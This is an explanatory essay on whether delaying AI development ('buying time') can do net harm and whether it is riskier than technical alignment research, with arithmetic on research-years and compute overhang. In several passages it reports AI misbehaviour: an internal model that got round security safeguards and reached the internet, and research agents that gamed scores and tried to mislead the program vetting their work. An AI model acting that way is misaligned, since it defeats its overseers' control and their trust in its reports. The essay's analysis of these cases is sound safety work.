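# Can buying time for AI safety do net harm, and is it riskier than technical alignment research?

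## What is in dispute, and the terms needed

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe have mostly tried to help in one of two ways. Some do technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Others try to delay dangerously capable AI so that this research has more time to succeed, which they call buying time. The dispute over whether buying time can do more harm than good, and whether it is riskier than alignment research, took its present form in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. That month, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers debate publicly, that about half of all alignment researchers should be buying time. They guessed that a fifth already were. They said that a few months earlier they had been telling nearly every technical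 person they met to work on alignment itself.

They gave four reasons for the change of mind. First, a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher, including the best ones, an extra year. Second, a year gained shortly before dangerous AI would be built ("end time") is worth more than a year now, because by then the field will be larger, know more and be able to study nearly finished systems. Third, many people would be better at explaining, demonstrating and organising than at original research, where the authors thought a few exceptional people do most of the good. Fourth, much of the work of buying time has side benefits, such as more trust between AI companies and more willingness to pay for safety.

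The authors listed the assumptions behind the recommendation. In 2022, they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within 5 to 15 years. They thought alignment was hard, since it was unlikely to come about by default and the approaches of the day seemed unlikely to work, and they thought existing efforts fell far short of what success would take. The recommendation is much weaker for a reader who rejects the assumption about timing or the one about difficulty, because extra time is of little use if alignment is easy, and there is already plenty of time if AGI won't arrive until 2080.

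They also conceded that many of the interventions had "serious downside risks", a point central to the later argument. Under a graph of how much good people do in each kind of work, they added that both curves should dip below zero, since either kind can leave the world worse off.

### Alignment, capabilities and timelines

Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. They choose a score, run the system many times, and adjust its internal settings to raise the score. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. If human raters award it, an answer that only looks right to the rater earns as much as one that is right. Larsen and colleagues cited work by Lauro Langosco in which a trained agent appeared to have learned the intended goal but had learned a different one. They also cited work by Alex Turner that formalises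 a related worry, that a system may tend to seek power whatever its goal, because power is useful for a wide range of goals.

If both findings hold for a system that can out-plan and out-argue people, its developers may discover that it has the wrong aim too late to correct it or switch it off. Most predictions of catastrophe rest on this reasoning. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, thinks the human species could realistically be "killed or disempowered" this way.

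Not everyone accepts this claim, and in 2022 its defenders did not always argue it well. *Ways to buy time*, the follow-up in which Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez described what their advice would look like in practice, drew a comment from someone who worked at an AI company and whom others in the thread called Rohin. He said he had asked at least 19 people for a case for working on alignment that he would not find clearly flawed, and two gave him one. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, basically did what its users wanted whenever it was able to, and many of the others could not give a good reason why a larger version would stop doing so. Rohin alone judged what counted as a flaw, so the count is better evidence of the quality of the arguments in circulation than of the size of the danger.

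A central dispute is whether good behaviour in systems that people can check carries over to systems that they cannot. By 2026 it had become harder to be confident that it does. That September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round the company's security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). One such escape is far from the end of human control, but it weakens arguments that rely on how well models have behaved so far.

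*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on how people develop AI and are not fixed in advance. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He wants more time for AI development because each of these takes time.

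Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they do it safely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that within four years, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given, dangerous level of capability. The term causes some confusion because a surprising result can shorten a person's timelines without changing when that AI will actually arrive. Buying time means trying to delay its arrival.

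AI development was still speeding up in late 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 30 November Amodei delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and called for the industry to slow down but not stop, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

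### What people do when they buy time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez mainly had persuasion in mind. Their reasoning was that people who build AI will do less capabilities research, publish less of it and hold back systems they are unsure of if they take the danger seriously and have something concrete they can do about it. The methods are talks at AI companies, one-to-one conversations, joint retreats, and papers that turn a philosophical worry into an experiment a sceptical engineer can inspect.

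Evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things or behaves deceptively, work later in the process. *Ways to buy time* sketches how one might cause a delay. An invented company, Magma, is about to release a model and calls in outside testers, who find that the model deceives people in certain settings. Magma holds the release back and works with the testers on a repair. The hope is that a sufficiently alarming result would also make Magma's competitors slow down. Such a delay yields end time because the dangerous system, or something close to it, already exists for researchers to study.

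Limits on publication slow the spread of ideas. Larsen and colleagues cite PaLM, a large language model whose makers reported a 15% speed-up from running parts of the network in parallel. Once such a technique is published, every competitor can use it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a wartime precedent. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged to keep nuclear research from circulating so that it would not help Germany.

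The remaining methods require more power to carry out. Carlsmith favours regulation that would bar a company from going ahead with a system that might endanger everyone until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. A government could also restrict the supply of the specialised chips that AI training depends on. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company can pause by itself. It can "burn a lead", which means using the months it is ahead of its nearest competitor to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. An international moratorium would bind several countries by treaty, with inspectors, much as existing agreements govern chemical weapons and nuclear material.

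Carlsmith mainly distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that works only if several take part. A lone developer can start immediately, but it gains no more time than its lead allows, and developers that stay in the race keep creating the risk it stepped back from. Collective restraint can last longer, but someone has to enforce it, and Carlsmith worries about how much power the enforcer would hold. Restraint can also vary in what it permits. The simplest moratorium would stop nearly all AI development, including much of the alignment research it was meant to allow time for.

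The range of these activities has widened since the dispute began. In 2022 the three authors said they had little experience with governance and even less with anything involving governments, and most of their proposals were aimed at a handful of companies. A month later, Grace took a slowdown to include anything that lowers the general pace of progress, moves effort from riskier projects to safer ones, or stops a category of work until people can be confident it is safe. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for laws that would block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. An argument for or against sending young researchers to talk to AI companies may not apply to such a law.

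### Is it one category?

Buying time also overlaps with alignment research. *Ways to buy time* lists seven kinds of work and marks three as purely technical: describing the risks more concretely, demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, and finding the holes in proposed solutions. The authors also thought these three could take in the most people. A researcher who followed their advice would therefore often have kept running experiments on AI models, but for a different audience.

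One commenter on Larsen and colleagues' original post wrote that buying time "isn't a very useful category", and classed evaluations as alignment research, as part of understanding models. Another reckoned that, with so broad a list of time-buying work, close to half of the field was buying time already. If so, the field had reached the 40 to 60% that Larsen and colleagues recommended before anyone took their advice, and the disagreement about where people should work is partly about labels.

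The most workable way to separate buying time from alignment research is by purpose. The same test counts as buying time if it is meant to make a company hold back a release, and as alignment research if researchers run it to find out whether a method of oversight works. Some experiments will serve both purposes, and any harm they do will count under both.

The more damaging form of the complaint is that the category is too mixed to be called good or bad as a whole. Even Larsen and colleagues, who champion it, thought that slowing only the most cautious of the leading companies would be harmful on balance, while they called measures that slow the whole field "robustly good". Rohin divided their follow-up list roughly in half. He thought one half would be net negative if people did it poorly, which he suspected they would. He thought the rest was great, but best done by joining the safety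 and governance teams inside AI companies. He objected partly to the scale, because he doubted that hundreds of people could do this work usefully, though he did not deny that a few could do it well.

Some general claims are possible, even though the complaint is right about blanket verdicts. Some possible harms come from the attempt to buy time. A campaign may irritate the people it needs to persuade, or alert someone who would like to own powerful AI to how powerful it is going to be. These harms depend on the method and the skill of whoever uses it, and they can occur even if AI is not delayed at all. Other harms occur only if there is a delay. A less careful developer may catch up in the meantime, or unused chips and ideas may accumulate and contribute to a sudden jump in AI progress afterwards. People will also go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have helped to cure. A treaty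 and a quiet change in one company's publication policy are very different attempts, but any delay they cause raises some of the same questions.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Buying time could be net negative" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides switch between them. It helps to imagine scoring every effect of a piece of work, good and bad, on one scale, where zero is what would have happened without it.

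The weakest claim is that buying time could do net harm. That is true of nearly anything ambitious, including alignment research, and Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez granted it in their caption.

A stronger claim is that buying time is more likely to do net harm than net good. The commenter Habryka came close to this when he predicted that the vast majority of efforts to buy time would make things worse, especially when the people behind them were not among the best thinkers on the subject. In the same comment, he named buying time as one of the top candidates for what he should do with his life.

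Another claim is that the work is bad in expectation. Its expected effect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. From here on, "net negative" means that this sum is below zero, so the work is worse in expectation than doing nothing once all its effects are counted. Rohin's guess that wide-scale outreach to AI researchers would be net negative is most naturally read as a claim of this kind.

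The last claim is about variance, which is how widely the possible effects of a piece of work spread around their average, for better or worse. People who call buying time riskier than alignment research often mean that its impact has higher variance, but either one could still be better on average.

Three invented cases show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their pattern matters. The last column gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) because it is in the same units as the outcomes.

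| Invented case | Possible outcomes | Chance of harm | Expected effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign that usually annoys people and occasionally wins a good law | 90%: −1; 10%: +20 | 90% | +1.1 | 6.3 |
| A rule that usually helps a little and occasionally hands the lead to a reckless developer | 90%: +1; 10%: −20 | 10% | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| A talk that reliably draws a few more people into building dangerous AI | 100%: −1 | 100% | −1 | 0 |

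The campaign will probably do harm, but it is still worth running if expected effect is what matters. The rule has a negative expected effect, even though it will probably do good. Their standard deviations are identical, so spread can't be used to identify the better bet. The talk does the same harm every time, so its spread is zero. The effects of buying time could therefore vary a lot without making it a bad idea, and it could usually go fine without being safe.

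Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the expected effect is good or bad, and small doubts about the odds can cause it. Suppose the rule in the table has probability *p* of handing the lead to a reckless developer. Its expected effect is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 20, or 1 − 21*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is about 4.8%. The rule does net good if *p* is 2%, with an expected effect of about +0.6, but net harm if *p* is 10%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a geopolitical accident precisely enough to be sure which side of 4.8% it falls on.

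Someone who wants a single number can choose a figure in the middle, such as 6%, and get an expected effect of about −0.3. That is a legitimate answer, but one new piece of evidence could turn it positive. The commenter TW123, who wanted more people to work on AI strategy and policy, described the same problem: "I'm not even sure of the sign of interventions people I trust pursue".

None of the four claims directly contradicts the recommendation by Larsen and colleagues, which compared buying time with the alignment research that the same people would otherwise have done. A researcher could agree that buying time does good on average and still decline to switch because she thinks her research does more good. She could also conclude that her research is mildly harmful, perhaps because companies use it to build more capable systems. In that case, even a time-buying project with zero expected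 effect would be an improvement.

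## What a year of delay is worth to alignment research

A researcher who switches to buying time gives up her own research but gives everyone else in the field a little longer to do theirs. Larsen and colleagues called this a multiplier effect. The value of this trade depends on the size of the field and on how much delay one person can cause.

### The multiplier argument

Let *r* be the number of researcher-years of alignment research the field does each year, where one researcher-year is what an average researcher gets done in a year. If dangerous AI arrives in *T* years, the field does *W* = *rT* researcher-years of research before then. With 300 researchers and ten years left, *W* is 3,000 researcher-years.

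One more researcher who works until the end adds *T*, or 10 researcher-years, to *W*. A delay of *d* years adds *rd*, because all 300 people keep working through it, so a one-year delay adds 300 researcher-years. Delay therefore adds more whenever *d* is greater than *T*/*r*, which here is a thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. Someone who spent a decade on buying time and delayed dangerous AI by two weeks would have added more to *W* than a decade of average research would.

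In this formula, doubling either the number of researchers or the time available doubles *W*. One commenter on the post leaned towards adding researchers, because the field was so small that doubling it looked fairly easy, while slowing AI meant getting many people to stop doing something they had strong incentives to do.

The same arithmetic limits how many people should switch. Suppose *B* of the field's *N* researchers switch to buying time, and each adds *k* years to the *T* years left. Total research becomes (*N* − *B*)(*T* + *kB*), which is greatest when *B* = *N*/2 − *T*/(2*k*). So however good people are at buying time, no more than half of the field should do it. Larsen and colleagues recommended 40 to 60%. With 300 equally good researchers and ten years left, moving 40% of them (120 people) is best only if each gains two months, for a total delay of 20 years. If each gains two weeks,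 the best number to move is about 20.

Larsen and colleagues can answer that researchers differ greatly in ability. They found it plausible that the best are worth more than 50 to 100 times as much as the median one. If 30 of the 300 are worth 50 median researchers each, then the field would lose only about 8% of its research if 150 median people left. The case for moving half the field therefore depends more on these differences in ability than on the multiplier, and it also depends on knowing which researchers are exceptional. Larsen and colleagues thought 6 to 12 months of trying would often show whether someone had a reasonable chance of being exceptional, but they admitted that picking out the exceptional people among the top tenth of junior researchers was extremely hard.

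### Linch's objection

None of this shows how much delay one person can cause. To estimate that, a commenter called Linch guessed that about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on AI capabilities. On those figures, buying time looked about 100 times less efficient than research.

If 30,000 people need *T* years to build dangerous AI, the job takes 30,000*T* person-years. If one of them leaves for good, the rest need about *T*/30,000 years longer, which is just under three hours if *T* is ten. The 300 alignment researchers together gain 300 × *T*/30,000, or *T*/100 researcher-years, which is a tenth of a researcher-year for the same *T*. The person who arranged the departure could have added *T* researcher-years by doing alignment research herself. To match that, she has to slow AI down 100 times as much as an average capabilities worker speeds it up.

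Larsen and colleagues believed that people could do better than that. In a footnote, they estimated that an alignment researcher who spent an hour on buying time would gain the field 1.5 to 5 "quality-adjusted research hours". They did not show their working and said they were still revising it. The table puts their estimate on the same scale as Linch's, assuming a field of 300 people.

| One person's work for one year | Delay to dangerous AI | Research gained |
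|---|---|---|
| Keeping one average capabilities worker, out of 30,000, from working | 18 minutes | 0.01 researcher-years |
| Matching one more alignment researcher | 29 hours | 1 researcher-year |
| Meeting the estimate of 1.5 to 5 hours per hour | 44 hours to 6 days | 1.5 to 5 researcher-years |

The estimate thus implies 150 to 500 times the leverage of removing one capabilities worker. Quality adjustment may explain part of the gap. If the hours gained are worth five to ten times as much as ordinary ones, the leverage needed falls to between 15 and 100 times. That is still a lot to expect of the median researcher the authors wanted to move.

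In Linch's calculation, persuading a capabilities worker to move into alignment gains *T*/100 from the delay and *T* from the new researcher's work. Larsen and colleagues listed extra alignment research as a side benefit of outreach, and thought most of the benefit of nearly all their proposals came from the time they would buy. For one-to-one persuasion, Linch's figures make the extra research worth 100 times as much as the delay.

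One reply was that the number of capabilities workers doesn't affect the comparison, since having more of them makes success less likely for researchers and time-buyers alike. That holds only if a given delay is equally hard to get however many people are building AI, which Linch doubted. Companies will adopt a safety method if it is cheap enough, and perhaps even be grateful for it, but asking people to hold off gets harder as more of them have a stake in going ahead.

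A better reply is that much of the work to buy time does not target individual employees. A rule that holds back every developer by a month gives a field of 300 researchers 25 researcher-years, whether the developers employ 3,000 people or 30,000. The net benefit then depends on how much work it took to win the rule. If 100 people campaign for three years, they use 300 person-years, which gains the field 25 researcher-years if they win a one-month delay and 600 if they win a two-year delay. Linch's factor of 100 is a fair warning to someone who plans to persuade engineers to quit, but it is much less relevant to regulation.

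### What the sum leaves out

Linch's calculation treats workers within each field as equally productive. Dropping that assumption doesn't by itself make buying time the better choice. If a few top researchers do most of the work in both fields, alignment gains more from each hour of delay, but removing an ordinary capabilities worker causes less delay, and the two effects offset each other. Buying time is the better choice only if the time-buyer can reach the top capabilities researchers or the managers who direct them.

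The calculation also assumes that AI slows in proportion to the number of people who leave. But a company that fills a vacancy within a month loses almost no time. Departures also don't reduce the supply of chips, so the more progress depends on computing power, the less each departure delays it. Any delay may also shrink later if developers catch up.

*W* measures effort, which is only a proxy for safety. If making AI safe takes 3,100 researcher-years and the field is on course for 3,000, an extra year could decide the outcome. If it takes 30,000, one more year almost certainly won't be enough, unless its results are much better than those of the years before. The commenter TW123 rejected the idea of a finish line and expected that there would always be more to do to make AI reliable. On that view, each year reduces risk somewhat, but probably by less than the year before.

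By 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 100. These figures count only staff at named organisations, so they miss many academics who do safety research under another label. A one-year delay is now worth about 600 researcher-years instead of 300. Linch's factor stays at 100 if the number of capabilities workers has also doubled.

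Non-technical work also grew from a quarter of the field to nearly half. Much of that work doesn't aim at delay, but the field has moved somewhat in the direction Larsen and colleagues wanted. Safety teams at the AI companies are still small. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

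### Why a year near the end may be worth more

So far every year of delay has counted the same, except that the field may be bigger in some years than in others. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of "end time", just before advanced AI arrives, was worth much more than an earlier year. One reader asked how a delay could add end time in particular, since any delay just makes the wait longer.

A one-year halt could come now or in ten years' time, when a company is about to finish a dangerous system. Either halt would make AI arrive in eleven years instead of ten, giving alignment researchers an extra year to work and their field an extra year to grow. Technical safety staff increased by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and at that rate the field would be 6.7 times its present size in ten years with either halt. But researchers would spend the extra year on today's models if the halt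 came now, and on something close to the dangerous system if it came later.

Two of the benefits that Larsen and colleagues listed come only from extra end time. Researchers would know which designs and training methods the dangerous system used, so they could test their ideas on it instead of guessing. They could also use advanced AI to help with the research. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that a year with such assistants would be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. They conceded that a general slowdown, such as one caused by companies publishing less, would yield neither benefit.

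A general slowdown still helps with research that has to happen in sequence. Some experiments cannot start until researchers understand the results of earlier ones, and adding staff doesn't remove that wait. If a line of work needs twelve successive years and only ten remain, a two-year delay will give it enough time, but doubling the staff will not. *W* = *rT* does not account for this, because it gives the same *W* for 600 people over five years as for 300 people over ten.

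Early work may also be worth more because, as the commenter Emrik pointed out, a good idea compounds as other researchers pick it up and work a little faster. If someone finds a method this year that makes all 300 researchers 1% more productive for the next decade, that adds 30 researcher-years, the same as a delay of about five weeks. Technical research can therefore have the same multiplier that favours buying time, provided that its results are useful to everyone else in the field. Emrik noted that outreach can compound in the same way and was unsure how to balance the two.

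### When AI systems do the research

The claim about AI assistants was a forecast in 2022, but by August 2026 it could be checked against an experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in smaller models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

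Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They first surveyed the literature, and they shared a forum and a leaderboard. In each round an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the target model. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers threw out any method that significantly lowered the target's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

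Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. They also improved results for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The test favored the agents, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human proposals 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

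The cost matters more for the value of time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chips, while a human researcher cost $150. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than one person's working day. Once research works like this, *r* depends on which AI models researchers can use and how much computing power they have, rather than on how many researchers there are. It could then be many times larger in the last year than in the first, as the argument for end time requires.

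The speed also counts against a long delay, at least for faults like these. If agents make most of their gains within two days, another year adds little. A delay would help most with research that agents can't do quickly, such as working out what to measure. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had good benchmarks, and when they let agents train against a single benchmark, the fixes did not carry over to other tests. They also expect some harder faults to show up only when a model has worked by itself for days, so each experiment would take a long time and researchers may need many of them. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

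Time near the end also raises a new problem, because the AI agents doing the research may not be trustworthy. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Eight times, an agent tried to mislead the program that vetted its proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable model might try harder, and checking its work would use up some of the time it saved.

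### Would a pause leave researchers with nothing to study?

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the strongest argument that a pause would slow alignment research. Nobody gets a complicated system right on the first attempt, so engineers have to observe how it behaves, correct it and observe it again. Belrose argued that alignment depends on the same process, and that a pause disrupts it by limiting researchers to the models that already exist. In 2023 that meant GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. Belrose considered it about as well aligned as it was likely to get, so researchers would have had more time to study it but little left to learn from it.

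Belrose also pointed to the history of alignment research. Before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments with simple learning programs. Belrose thought most of this work achieved nothing, and some of it left people with false ideas that were hard to correct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later said its efforts had failed. Belrose contrasted this record with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had since turned large language models into helpful assistants by training them on human ratings of their answers. Belrose concluded that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, and that alignment research could hardly flourish while governments held back capabilities.

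The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had paused AI before 2020. There were far fewer researchers then, and they had no good models because nobody had built any. A pause in 2026 would leave a much larger field of researchers with models that already write most of the code at the big AI companies.

Researchers also still have things to learn from existing models. Chen and colleagues' agents closed 85% of the deception gap on Gemma-2-2B, a small model that Google had released two years earlier. Even after Anthropic's full alignment training, the released Opus 4.8 closes only 72% of the gap on Petri, an automated audit that puts models into tempting situations. The best models are therefore still some way from being as well aligned as they can be.

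But the Gemma result also supports Belrose's argument. The agents that found the fix ran on Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. If the world had stopped at the models of 2024, researchers would still have had Gemma, but they would have had to study it without Opus 4.8.

Another experiment supports Belrose's worry that lessons from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents looked for ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker one as its teacher, as people may one day have to train AI that is cleverer than they are. On small models, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by relying on the weak teacher, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But the best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. Anthropic tried only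 one method there, in a simple test, so the failure may not mean much.

Chen and colleagues had more success when they worked directly on a large model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix a version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had been through only the early part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. So a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least for the ten faults they measured, but this work couldn't start until the stronger model had been built.

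Belrose's argument is therefore a good one against a long pause that starts early. It is much weaker against end time, when there are nearly finished systems to study. Carlsmith would avoid the problem by applying restraint again at each new level of capability, with researchers studying the systems they have until they meet the safety standard for building the next ones. The loop that Belrose wants to protect would then keep running, though more slowly. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes.

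Approving development step by step is harder to arrange than a simple ban, because an inspector may need to see how a company trains its models. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would show that to a body with Chinese staff. He thinks a simple ban might still be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough, but expects it to be hard to sustain for decades.

### What people could do with the time

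The value of a year also depends on how people plan to use it. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are so few and slow that they would need a very long delay if alignment turns out to be hard. He puts more hope in research that AI systems do largely or entirely by themselves. That needs fewer years, but any restraint would have to leave researchers with capable models and plenty of computing power.

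Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent advocates of an international ban on superintelligence, want to use the time a ban would buy to enhance human intelligence. They doubt that even today's geniuses could solve alignment, and would leave it to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, because scientists would have to find a method that works and use it to enhance people, who would then need time to do the research. He adds that enhanced people might seek power for themselves, much as a misaligned AI might.

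A faster version would copy human brains into computers, where the copies could run quickly and in large numbers, as automated researchers can. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still a long way off, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a big increase in effort could make a large difference. AI could also speed up the work. He still expects brain copying to take longer than building good automated alignment researchers, because experiments on living tissue are slow.

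People could also spend the time preparing society for advanced AI, strengthening the restraint, or deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. Carlsmith thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake, and doubts that people could prevent it forever.

These plans need very different amounts of time. Two extra years could greatly help automated research if AI systems are good enough by then to do it and people can check the results. They would do almost nothing for a plan to raise a generation of smarter scientists unless many more years followed. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he is much less sure it could do so for decades, which is one reason he would use the time for automated alignment research.

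## Whether progress catches up after a delay

So far, we have assumed that a one-year delay makes dangerous AI arrive a year later. But developers may make up some of the lost time afterwards. If they train nothing large for a year while chips get cheaper and investors keep putting money in, their next model could be a much bigger step than usual. The unused stock of chips, money and ideas is called an overhang, and the risk of creating one is among the main technical objections to a pause.

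The word "overhang" has caused so much confusion that *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, recommends avoiding it or defining it every time. He says an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. Other people use the word for the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the power needed to run it. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run, which would have let its developer run about 1,250 copies on the training chips. From here on, "overhang" has Stein-Perlman's meaning, extended to money and ideas.

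### The argument

The argument against a pause needs five premises.

1. The restraint stops developers from training larger models but leaves chips, money and ideas to accumulate.
2. Enough of them accumulate to make a difference.
3. The restraint ends suddenly, or developers find a way round it.
4. Developers can quickly turn what has accumulated into more capable AI.
5. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress made steadily, and this extra danger outweighs the value of the time gained.

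In *Pause For Thought*, a review on Astral Codex Ten of the 2023 debate that Belrose took part in, the blogger Scott Alexander applied the argument to a six-month pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and when it ended every company would rush to use six months of improvements at once. Alexander concluded that such a pause would be counterproductive because it would replace gradual progress with sudden progress. He also reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway. If so, the pause would gain no time, but it would also create little overhang.

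Many ways of slowing AI do not satisfy the first premise. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Stein-Perlman points out that slowing the spread of ideas or making computing power more expensive does not build up a stock that could be released later. The overhang argument is strongest against a cap on the size of training runs, and even there he thought an overhang might not be a problem.

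### How much would accumulate

Belrose calculated how much more computing power a developer could buy after a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Belrose expected this to continue through a pause, because the same chips have many other uses and governments would find it hard to stop research on them. At that rate, a developer could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause.

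Most proposed pauses are much shorter. Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model by six weeks, and at Belrose's rate, chips improve by about 3% in that time.

But better chips account for only a small part of the recent growth in computing power used for training. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the leading developers may be able to keep increasing that computing power fivefold each year for another year or two. That is 2.3 doublings a year, of which better chips provide only 0.4 on Belrose's trend. Most of the rest has to come from buying more chips and using a larger share of them for training. The table shows how much more computing power a developer could use for training after a pause, first if only chips improve and then if everything else keeps growing too.

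| Length of pause | Better chips only | All growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 1.15 times | 2.2 times |
| One year | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| Two years | 1.7 times | 25 times |

For a short pause, then, the size of the overhang depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips. Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to think a halt would reduce investment. New models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. They also attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and speed up research directly. These effects would weaken if models stopped improving.

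A cap on training wouldn't end demand for chips, because companies could still sell their existing models and would need chips to run them. Belrose added that cheaper chips make existing models more capable, because a model does better when it can try many ideas and check its own work. Those gains would offset some of the delay, but they would also make the eventual jump in capability smaller, since some of the progress would already have happened.

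The effect of a pause on the supply of chips also depends on how long data centres take to build. Epoch AI argues that larger expansions of computing power take longer to complete, which will slow the growth of each developer's total stock and eventually of its training runs. It also argues that uncertainty about returns keeps investors from paying for a huge expansion all at once. If a data centre takes two years to build, a one-year ban on training would hardly affect the supply of chips, because the data centres due to open that year would already be at least half built. A five-year ban would give investors time to cancel projects, and a developer that cancelled would have to wait two years for new data centres after the ban ended. A short pause therefore probably leaves most of the growth in chips intact, while a long one could leave much less than a simple extrapolation suggests.

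### Can developers use it all at once?

Stein-Perlman contrasted two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes work after a pause. In one, progress continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause puts the developer two years behind for good. In the other, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer returns to that curve as soon as the pause ends. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

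The same uncertainty affects another common objection, that a careful developer will lose its lead if it pauses. If developers quickly make up delayed progress, the one that paused soon regains its lead. If they don't, it loses its lead, but there is no jump in progress after the pause. Both problems could occur to some degree, but the worse one is for a given developer, the milder the other should be.

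Progress is unlikely to catch up completely and immediately after a delay, because engineers learn from each model how to build the next. A developer that skips a step has to learn those lessons late or do without them. Stein-Perlman expected a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> arithmetic operations to go better if the developer had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Similarly, if someone in 2018 had obtained enough chips for a training run the size of GPT-4's, the resulting model would presumably have been weaker than GPT-4, because people have since found better training methods, but nobody knows how much weaker.

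A cap on large runs would still permit smaller experiments, which could fill part of the gap. Stein-Perlman doubted that developers would switch to improving their methods, partly because he saw no reason they wouldn't have made those improvements already. Some improvements also become possible or worthwhile only at larger scale. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* agreed that researchers could not change direction overnight, and thought limits on computing power would therefore buy at least a moderate amount of time.

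The shortage of computing power gives a possible answer to Stein-Perlman's doubt. Epoch AI warns that developers may find it harder to get computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods. If these experiments compete with big training runs for chips, a ban on the big runs would free chips for experiments. Developers might come out of a pause with fewer lessons about scale but better methods than they would otherwise have had, so the overhang would include ideas as well. A limit on the total supply of chips would not have this effect.

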